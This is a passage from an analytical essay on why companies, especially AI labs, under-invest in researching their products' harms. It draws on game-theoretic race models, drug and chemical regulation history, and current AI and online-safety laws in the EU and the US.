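Some critics don't accept that the companies are trapped. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Mowshowitz argues more narrowly that moving resources from capabilities to safety would serve each lab's purely selfish interests, because customers would use and buy more AI if it were safer.

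The companies reply that a lab stopping alone would give up its place to someone less careful. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab does some good, but much less than a common rule would. The companies' argument is stronger against a long halt in training than against a few more months of testing. It hardly applies to research that delays nothing, so Mowshowitz could be right about such research even if the companies are right about the race.

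Other critics suspect that the companies want common rules because such rules can protect large firms from small ones. A $2 million study takes a fifth of Alder's $10 million profit, but all the profit of a start-up that earns $2 million. In August the White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government review a new model for up to 30 days before release. The White House decided not to publish the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the big companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. That could hurt their makers if approval becomes a selling point, or help them catch up because they face fewer obstacles.

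A rule can reduce harm even if it also protects incumbents. The suspicion of such protection is therefore a reason to examine how a rule treats small firms, not to reject all rules. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

How companies respond to proposed rules is better evidence of their motives than the commitments they sign. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill.

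If Bores is right, OpenAI behaved in those states more like the betting apps than like Alder, which has reason to welcome a rule. A company might also oppose a state's rule because it wants a single national one. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments haven't yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company's lack of such a policy was "the big issue."

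### "The Chinese won't pause"

US officials object to a slowdown even if every American company agrees to it. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

This is the companies' argument applied to countries, and it is a serious one against an American pause. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. But it is not an argument against a joint pause, which the signatories of Pacing the Frontier wanted to make possible. Ball suggested starting with only the United States and China, and some experts have proposed a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, with inspections and limits on both sides. Bessent's prediction about China may be right as long as neither country can check on the other, and the Chinese could make the same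 prediction about the Americans.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes the greatest risks when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A government that cares only about staying ahead is close to that position, and research into the dangers of its own AI would do little to slow it down.

The administration hasn't always acted on this view. In the summer of 2026, export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. Both cases concerned release, so the companies could presumably continue their research, but the government accepted some commercial delay for the sake of security.

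The China objection is much weaker against harm research than against a pause, because much of that research doesn't delay the next model. When a test does cause a delay, the disadvantage depends on the test's length, and Bessent's argument gives no reason to treat a three-week test like a halt of several years.

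## When competition rewards harm research

In the apps' game, an app that skips its study takes $3 million of business from one that doesn't. But if Alder's study let it fix faults that parents notice, some parents might leave Birch for Alder. Suppose the app that studies takes $3 million from the app that skips, so *s* is −3. A study still costs 2 and each skipped study still costs every firm 1.5, so the temptation to skip is 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5. Both apps then study without any rule or agreement.

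Competition can even make both apps study harm when they would earn more if neither did. If each skipped study costs every firm only 0.8, each app earns 8.4 when neither studies and 8 when both do. But an app that studies alone earns 10.2 and one that skips alone earns 6.2, so both study. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but this time it benefits users.

### Accidents that cost the seller money

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found this kind of pressure in a model of companies that build products on someone else's AI. His example is a group of travel agencies that all use one provider's language model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Events run in this order:

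1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Some of the training data can come from red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming is harm research, and training the model on the results is mitigation. Tsoy counts both as safety investment.

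A safer chatbot has fewer accidents, so each sale costs the agency less and it can sell more. Some of those sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they cancel out. With *n* agencies, cutting costs is therefore worth more to one agency than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(*n* − 2))/(2 − γ)

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 2.3.

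The table applies Tsoy's formulas to that value of γ, assuming that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. It shows how much safety data is used for each chatbot, on a scale where 100 is the amount two competing agencies would choose.

| Agencies | What they choose | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
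| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

The competing agencies always choose more safety than would maximize the industry's profit, but each chooses less as the number of rivals grows. With more rivals, each agency sells less, so it saves less by reducing accidents.

The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety work helps every agency, but it keeps only part of the resulting gain through its subscription fees. If it keeps half, and quadrupling its safety data only doubles the value of that data to each agency, it collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

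Agencies that still do some of their own training make up for the shortfall, so their chatbots are no less safe. But each agency pays separately for work the provider could do once for all of them, just as Alder and Birch would if each ran the same sleep study. If the provider does so much training that the agencies stop doing their own, the amount it chooses to do determines how safe the chatbots are.

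Tsoy also tested several regulations:

| Regulation | Effect on safety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety for the agencies' chatbots | Higher, unless they already meet it | Agencies may stop using AI if it is too strict |
| Minimum safety work by the provider | Never lower, and higher if it exceeds what the agencies would reach themselves | The provider may leave the market if it is too strict |
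| Larger fines for accidents | Higher | Lower profits |
| Subsidies for safety work | Higher if they go to whoever is doing the work | Public cost |

A moderate minimum for the provider can raise profits even when it leaves safety unchanged, because it saves the agencies from repeating work. Shifting some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, since the provider passes the cost on. All these results assume perfect enforcement.

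Tsoy's model is good evidence that competition doesn't always discourage safety, but it leaves out much of what drives an AI race. It includes no prize for being first and excludes catastrophes. The agencies in the model also pay for their chatbots' accidents. When Tsoy adds harm to customers that costs the agencies nothing, this changes the level of safety that is best for society but not the level the agencies choose.

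### A disaster that would end both firms' profits

Two firms that would lose everything in the same disaster may hold back even if no customer rewards them for it. Fudenberg and Koh worked out when, in the model of safe pacing from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. It has three main parts:

- A firm's **capability** is the sum of its past development. At every moment it chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing.
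- The **safety threshold** is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- The **hazard** is zero as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and may grow with the distance.

A firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 40 percent and β is 20 percent for each year of full-speed development, the threshold rises at half speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year until disaster strikes. If both keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 10 percent a year and there is no disaster. Racing therefore adds 10 points of growth, and both firms prefer it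 if the hazard is below

(1 − *g*)(α − β) = 10 percent a year

The second cutoff comes from a firm that is slightly ahead. It alone determines how far capability exceeds the threshold, so it can remove the danger by slowing down, even if its rival keeps racing to catch up. This costs the leader 20 points of its own growth. It will slow down anyway if the hazard is above

(1 − *g*)α = 20 percent a year

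| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms prefer | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Both racing | Only racing |
| 10% to 20% | Both pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Both pacing | Only pacing |

At low risk, the firms race because racing suits both of them, so they are not in a trap. But the risk is low only by the firms' standard, which counts only their own lost profits. A hazard of 9 percent a year is low by that standard, yet it means a 36 percent chance of disaster within five years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted everyone else's losses.

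At intermediate risk, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, where each holds back if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader faces a rival that will race no matter what. The leader's payoff would be about 1.5 percent lower if it slowed until the rival caught up than if it kept racing, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the rival to match its slower pace after catching up.

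When the risk is high, fear of disaster is enough to restrain firms, provided they aren't already far above the threshold. A leader far above it may keep racing, because pausing would slow its growth and its existing systems would stay dangerous until safety caught up. This kind of restraint is therefore easiest to establish early.

Gan's model gives a less hopeful result, with three labs racing despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, because the labs compete for a prize and choose their pace only once. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can respond to each other at any time, so the more hopeful result depends on rivals being few and able to watch each other.

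Faster progress on safety also helps, because a firm that paces itself then gives up less growth. If the threshold rose at nine-tenths of full speed instead of half, the two cutoffs would fall from 10 and 20 percent to 2 and 4 percent. Harm research could plausibly make the threshold rise faster, but firms in the model don't pay for that research, because the threshold rises by itself.

The firms in the model also know how large the hazard is. Real firms that believed it was 5 percent a year when it was actually 25 percent would race, and only research could correct them. Fear of a shared disaster therefore gives a company a good reason to slow down once it has evidence of the danger, but a much weaker reason to look for that evidence.

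### Progress that rivals can't see

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival can respond. The rival never closes the gap, even if it then races forever, and the cheating firm earns more until disaster strikes. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable.

With the same figures as before, and a discount rate of 25 percent a year, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is no longer than this:

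| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

If the delay is longer, both firms would still be better off pacing, but secrecy turns the problem of trust into a trap because neither can count on the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

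### The race to the top

The models so far leave out companies copying each other's good behaviour. In a "race to the top", a leading company's safety work makes its rivals look careless until they copy it. Anthropic says it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 partly because it hoped other AI companies would introduce similar policies.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and these frameworks also became a foundation for regulation, including in California. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop theirs. CA23 (2026), in the mostly critical post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

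This is fairly good evidence that companies copy safety policies, but weaker evidence that competition made them do it, since some may have wanted to satisfy governments or prevent stricter laws. Copying a policy also takes little effort, and twelve companies can publish similar documents while doing very different amounts of testing.

Imitation can also lower standards. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the third version of its policy, in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A rival that had copied the first version under pressure might be glad to copy this change too.

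The latest exchange came on November 30, when Anthropic announced a pause in general releases. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report, adds that Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also began a trial in which, for 14 days after training a more capable model, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This gives its researchers time to study the new model's capabilities and risks, so the company gave up some speed for harm research.

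OpenAI published two safety principles for the whole industry within hours, but it had probably prepared them earlier, so its speed may not be evidence of a race to the top. It had released a new safety framework on November 18, and Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. The two companies may be influencing each other.

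InfoQ found few supporters among the replies to Amodei or to Altman's post, and took its headline, "I really hope Google crushes them", from a user's reply to Amodei. Angry replies are poor evidence of what people will buy, but these don't suggest that restraint is winning customers.

Staff may care more, and if good researchers refuse to work for a company that avoids studying harm, replacing them adds to the cost of skipping the research. Alder's original temptation to skip, worth $3.5 million a year, would disappear if losing staff cost it more than that. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI over such concerns, but nobody has shown that departures like his cost an AI company more than it gains by avoiding awkward research.

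Recruitment can also work against a race to the top. A larger share of Anthropic's employees than of OpenAI's signed the Pacing the Frontier statement on its first evening, perhaps partly because people who worry about AI prefer to work at Anthropic. If these people gather at the company that already does the most harm research, other companies have fewer employees to demand it.

### A model that gave up some hacking ability

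The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers a small test of whether safety has to weaken a company's competitive position. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, on October 23, 2026, amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at breaking into software as training went on, although the company had not intended this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, then removed both while keeping ordinary coding tasks. In the company's own test, the model had to take control of software such as the Linux kernel by exploiting recently disclosed flaws. A version trained with both left in succeeded in 90.5 percent of tasks within three attempts,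 and the released version succeeded in 81 percent.

The model did well anyway. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that on December 3 the model led all open-weight models on another of the firm's indexes, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323.

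So a company can give up some of a dangerous ability and stay ahead of its closest rivals. But Moonshot gave up only 9.5 points, and as Maier points out, 81 percent is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot reported how the removal affected Kimi's hacking score but not how it affected the other scores, so Kimi might have led by more without the removal. Moonshot also said it didn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what closed models already offered, a limit that rises whenever a closed model improves.

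Removing the data was mitigation rather than harm research, so Kimi's lead can't show that harm research helps a firm compete. Moonshot did some harm research when it traced where the ability came from and compared the two versions. It published a result that was not entirely flattering, and the model still ranked first among open-weight models. This is one encouraging case, but the research concerned a danger that people were already worried about, and Moonshot could present the findings with a partial fix.

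### Visible quality, who bears the harm, and how soon

With the original payoffs, Alder would choose to study harms if doing so won it more than $500,000 a year from an app that didn't. Parents can't see a study, so Alder would have to win them over with a better app. That can work when research helps a company fix faults that customers notice. For example, a travel agency has to find out which questions its chatbot gets wrong before it can correct them, and the agency that does so first will have fewer angry customers. Customers may also distrust a company that publishes no findings, as some do in Polinsky and Shavell's model, but only if they already suspect a risk.

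Competition rewards harm research only if the harm also costs the company something. Tsoy's agencies pay for each accident, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose all their future profits. The five betting apps pay nothing for their customers' addiction, so they have no commercial reason to study it, even if the families can see it.

Even a large loss may not deter firms from skipping research if it comes years later. Suppose each skipped study causes every app a loss of 6, which is more than the 5 that an app gains by skipping. If the loss is immediate, both apps study. If it comes five years later and the apps discount the future at 10 percent a year, it counts as only 6/1.1⁵ = 3.7 today. Both apps then skip, although both would be better off if both studied. With these figures, a delay of two years is enough to create the trap.

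Competing phone makers have commercial reasons to test their batteries, because a maker usually has to pay soon after one catches fire. But the harm from teenagers' lost sleep falls mostly on them and their schools, and any lawsuit is years away, so competing with Birch gives Alder little reason to find out whether its product keeps teenagers awake.

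## Rules that change the payoffs

In the original example, a harm study costs $2 million (*k*), an app that skips its study takes $3 million of business from its rival (*s*), and each skipped study costs every app $1.5 million (*b*). Alder therefore gains $3.5 million a year by skipping. A government can end the trap by making skipping less profitable, or studying more profitable, by more than that amount.

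Suppose a regulator fines any app that skips its harm study. If the regulator catches every offender, a fine above $3.5 million, Alder's gain from skipping, is enough to deter it. If the regulator catches one in four, the fine has to exceed $14 million, because Alder has only a 25 percent chance of paying it. That is more than the $11.5 million Alder would earn in a year as the only app that skips. Legal caps can also keep fines too low. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, limits fines to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. If Alder took in $50 million a year, such a cap would limit its fine to $3 million, and it would skip its study even if it were certain to be caught.

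A fine that works costs the apps nothing. Both study, neither pays, and each earns 8 instead of 7.

A government can also make research more attractive, by paying for it or by protecting companies from the consequences of what they find.

| Policy | What Alder gains by skipping ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Government pays the whole cost of the study | 1.5 |
| Findings cost Alder no users and no lawsuits | 0.5 |
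| Both of these | −1.5 |
| Fine of 4 with certain detection | −0.5 |

Payment and protection together make studying harms the better choice for a firm, but neither is enough alone. With full protection, the government would need to pay only a little over a quarter of the cost.

The third row is optimistic because it assumes that Alder's entire loss of 3 comes from bad publicity and lawsuits. If 2 of the 3 came from releasing the feature late, protection would save Alder only 1. Payment and protection together would then leave a temptation of 0.5, and Alder would still skip the research. Confidentiality doesn't shorten the three-month delay, but a rule that makes Birch wait as well removes the disadvantage.

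### A duty to test

A law could require every video app to test a new feature for harm before releasing it. An app that tested would then not lose users to a rival that skipped the test. Such a law would also be legally safer for rivals than agreeing among themselves to wait. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow down. Four subscribers to AI chatbots then filed a proposed class action accusing the two companies, Google and Elon Musk's AI company of breaching antitrust law by coordinating (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

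Companies can satisfy a testing duty with a bad test. Suppose Birch can run a token study for $200,000 that takes no time, finds nothing and satisfies the inspectors. Compared with an honest study, it saves Birch 1.8 in costs and keeps the 3 of business, but Birch bears the usual 1.5 in shared loss. Birch therefore gains 3.3 by faking the test, almost as much as it used to gain by skipping it.

Birch could follow a respectable procedure and still truthfully report no clear effect, simply by studying too few teenagers. Suppose automatic playback costs teenagers half an hour of sleep, and their sleep varies with a standard deviation of an hour and a half. A researcher comparing two equal groups would need about 280 teenagers in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. With forty teenagers, the chance would be about 18 percent, so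 Birch would have a better than four-in-five chance of finding no clear effect.

A regulator that knows enough about the product can prescribe the study's sample size and method. It can also change who loses from an inconclusive study. An inconclusive study suits Birch if the law requires only that a study be done, but if the law requires convincing evidence before release, Birch has to pay for a better study or keep the feature off the market. American drug law has required evidence of this kind since 1962.

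### Drug trials as a precedent

A 1938 law required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected, and it didn't have to show that the drug worked. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, nearly all outside the United States. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking its distributor for more safety data.

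Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962, which required a company to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that its drug did what it claimed. They also replaced the 60-day wait with a requirement that the FDA approve each drug. Until then, companies that paid for careful trials had competed with companies that spent the money on advertising, and few doctors could tell the difference. Under the amendments, a company could no longer reach the market first by skipping the trials.

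The amendments also applied to drugs that companies had introduced since 1938. Expert panels began reviewing these for the FDA in 1966. By 1984, the agency had considered 3,443 products. It judged 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, and had yet to decide on 167. "Not effective" often meant that the maker had produced no good evidence that the drug worked, which doesn't prove it was useless. Almost a third of the products had been sold without such evidence. The review took nearly two decades, partly because companies fought it. Upjohn defended Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics, until it lost in court in 1970.

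The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced more than 40 new chemical compounds a year in the decade before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated from sales figures that the share of ineffective drugs among the new ones had hardly changed, so the law seemed to have blocked good drugs along with bad ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

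His critics replied that the number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, before the law passed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later found that FDA reviewers had already been weighing effectiveness informally in those years, which makes any before-and-after comparison less reliable. The number also fell in Britain, which had no such requirement for most of the 1960s. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and threefold in Britain. That suggests regulation caused much of the American decline, but not all of it.

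Peltzman also assumed doctors would stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. The thousand or so products that failed the FDA's review suggest doctors were slow to do this. He was probably right that patients waited longer for some good drugs, but the market probably wasn't removing the bad ones, as the law's defenders argued.

The precedent supports requiring companies to test more strongly than it supports requiring proof of safety before every release. A company testing whether a drug works hopes to find an effect, while a company researching harm hopes to find none, and rare harms are hard to rule out. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A regulator that required proof that an app was harmless would probably approve no apps.

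In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced AI models to aircraft, cars and drugs, and proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also complains that drug approval typically takes seven to eight years and calls for faster methods. If AI approval took that long, today's models would be obsolete before a regulator approved them.

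### A duty to disclose

Lawmakers often require disclosure instead, which spares the regulator from designing tests. But Polinsky and Shavell proved that a company that must publish whatever it learns may choose not to investigate.

American chemical law combined a strong duty to report with a weak duty to test. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it learns that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The agency could order a company to run tests, but generally only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. It therefore often needed some data before it could order tests. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when the programme began. Congress made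 such orders easier to issue in 2016.

The same law could be expensive for a company that did look for harm. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, to settle claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The information included a 1981 finding that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont deserved the penalty, but if it had never tested its workers' blood, it would have had no findings to withhold.

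A government can reduce this problem by also requiring companies to test for harm. A cheaper remedy would be to make them disclose what they haven't tested. If Alder had to tell parents that nobody had tested automatic playback on teenagers, trusting parents might start to worry, and a clean test result would then be worth paying for. A company could lie about what it knew, but it could also do that under an ordinary disclosure law.

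### Strict liability

Strict liability works like a fine equal to the harm. Alder does the study if it expects that skipping it would add more than $3.5 million in damages. If only a quarter of the harm leads to successful claims, the study must prevent more than $14 million in harm to be worth doing for Alder. If courts also take five years to award damages, and Alder discounts the future at 10 percent a year, that threshold rises to $22.5 million.

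The large advantage of strict liability over a testing duty is that a token study doesn't protect the company. Birch has to pay for the teenagers' lost sleep whether or not its forty-person survey was honest, so nobody has to judge the survey. This makes strict liability the best of these tools against faked research, as long as injured users can prove what hurt them and the company still has money when they do.

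Courts can make harm easier to prove. Wagner, who studied makers of toxic chemicals that avoided testing, proposed letting judges presume that a chemical caused an injury if its maker had failed to do minimal tests. The company could then escape liability only by producing the missing evidence. A new EU directive on product liability partly does this. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. If a company refuses a court's order to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely.

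The directive still requires a defect, and it normally excuses a company if nobody could have discovered that defect with the science of the time. That defence depends on what anyone could have found out, so a company can't use it merely because it chose not to look. But if a harm can be found only in Alder's private data, the two sides may argue for years about what was discoverable.

In the United States, the verdicts against Meta and Google in March 2026 led some lawyers to recommend more measurement. *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes Amy Mushahwar, a partner at Lowenstein Sandler, who said companies "should have metrics" if they have a safety program. Another lawyer thought platforms might explore simpler options such as warning labels. A company can add a label without running a study, so liability can change a product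 without leading to harm research.

### Paying for research and protecting it

A subsidy alone would have to exceed $3.5 million to get Alder to run a $2 million study. With a subsidy that large, some companies would run studies just for the money, and others would collect it for studies they had already planned.

American drug law has a subsidy of this kind. Since 1997, a company that tests a drug in children at the FDA's request has received six more months without generic competition, whatever the tests show. Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated in 2007 that, across nine drugs, the median company gained $134 million after the cost of the trials, with results ranging from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $508 million. The reward got companies to run trials they had neglected, but its size depended on how well a drug sold, not on how badly children's doctors needed the information. In 2003,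 Congress also required companies to test many new drugs in children.

Paying regardless of the result is worth copying, because if a government paid only for clean results, companies would have more reason to run studies too small to detect harm.

Legal protection for companies that investigate their own harms costs taxpayers less but can leave victims worse off. One model is a policy the EPA revised in 2000. A company that discovers its own violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, and it can refuse these terms to repeat offenders and in cases of serious harm.

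The EPA offered an earlier amnesty in 1991, limiting penalties for companies that handed over studies they should have reported under the chemicals law. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. This shows that companies will disclose a great deal when penalties are limited, but it doesn't show that they will do more research, since they had already finished these studies. If companies expect another amnesty, they might even be more likely to keep their next findings secret.

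Protecting harm research too broadly would undermine the courts. Meta's internal research helped New Mexico's lawyers make their case, and a law that kept all such research out of court would have helped Meta more than its users. A narrower law could leave Alder fully liable for the harm but forbid plaintiffs to cite a study it did promptly and published as proof of willfulness, which can multiply damages. Alder would lose this protection if it hid the findings or did nothing about them. The law wouldn't remove the whole penalty for bad findings, but it would keep a company from owing more damages because it did the research.

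Regulators can also unintentionally make record-keeping look risky. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about recent AI security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The commission needs such documents to protect consumers, but a company that expects a subpoena has a reason to write less down, unless the law also punishes it for keeping no records.

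### What current law requires

Laws on AI and online safety differ in whether a company has to look for harm or only report what it already knows.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to children and to physical and mental wellbeing, which would cover lost sleep. The companies must also reduce the risks they find, keep the supporting documents for three years, pay for a yearly outside audit and publish a report.

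In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The European Commission objected that TikTok hadn't first assessed the risk of addiction, as the rule required. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to assess properly how infinite scroll, automatic playback and notifications could harm its users. According to Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, it issued more preliminary findings against TikTok and the shopping site Temu in November. The February case matters for harm research because it treats failing to assess harm as an offence in itself. The law can still lead to token assessments, though. When the platforms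 published their first assessments in late 2024, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the assessments contained few measurements and little about product design.

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

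California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be similar. Amodei calls both laws transparency legislation, which is mostly right, but developers must also run any test they promise in their plans. Each developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

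The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by two members of Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would go further by having licensed outside organisations audit the largest developers twice a year. The auditors would check whether a developer had followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, and four days of fines at that rate would exceed Alder's temptation.

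| Law or proposal | Who has to comply | Does the company have to look for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | Yes, including harm to children and mental wellbeing |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Yes, for large-scale risks |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | AI developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, for catastrophes, by methods they choose |
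| Great American AI Act, draft | The same size of developer | Yes, for catastrophes, with auditors judging the methods |
| Same draft | Developers with revenue of $50–500 million | No, but they would have to publish certain assessments if they made them |

The last row describes a duty to disclose without a duty to test. A medium-sized developer would have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk that it made under a safety plan, but only the largest developers would be required to have such a plan. A medium-sized developer could therefore skip the assessment and have nothing to disclose.

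The draft would also bar any government from regulating an activity on the basis of information that a developer gave the federal AI centre about it. This might make developers more candid, but it could also leave officials with proof of a danger and no power to act on it. It isn't clear how the clause fits with the centre's power to refer violations for enforcement. Injured people could still demand the developer's own documents in court.

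The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits and varied developers' duties by their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI law was still unclear and that states might move faster.

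None of the American laws in the table would require Alder to study sleep. California has dealt with automatic playback more directly, through a law signed in September 2026 that bars platforms from offering it to users under 16. The law doesn't require any company to do research first. Another new California law requires outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots, so their makers will have to give auditors access.

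A general duty to study harm may also be unconstitutional in the US. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material and report how they would reduce the risk. The court thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about speech. A duty to measure hours of sleep might be upheld, since it concerns a feature rather than what the videos say.

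### Capture, small firms and moves abroad

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process economists call regulatory capture. Drug regulation gives his argument some support. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that the stricter rules after 1962 had badly damaged small companies' research, while the largest companies lost less and gained sales as competitors disappeared. A rule can therefore lead to useful trials while also benefiting large companies.

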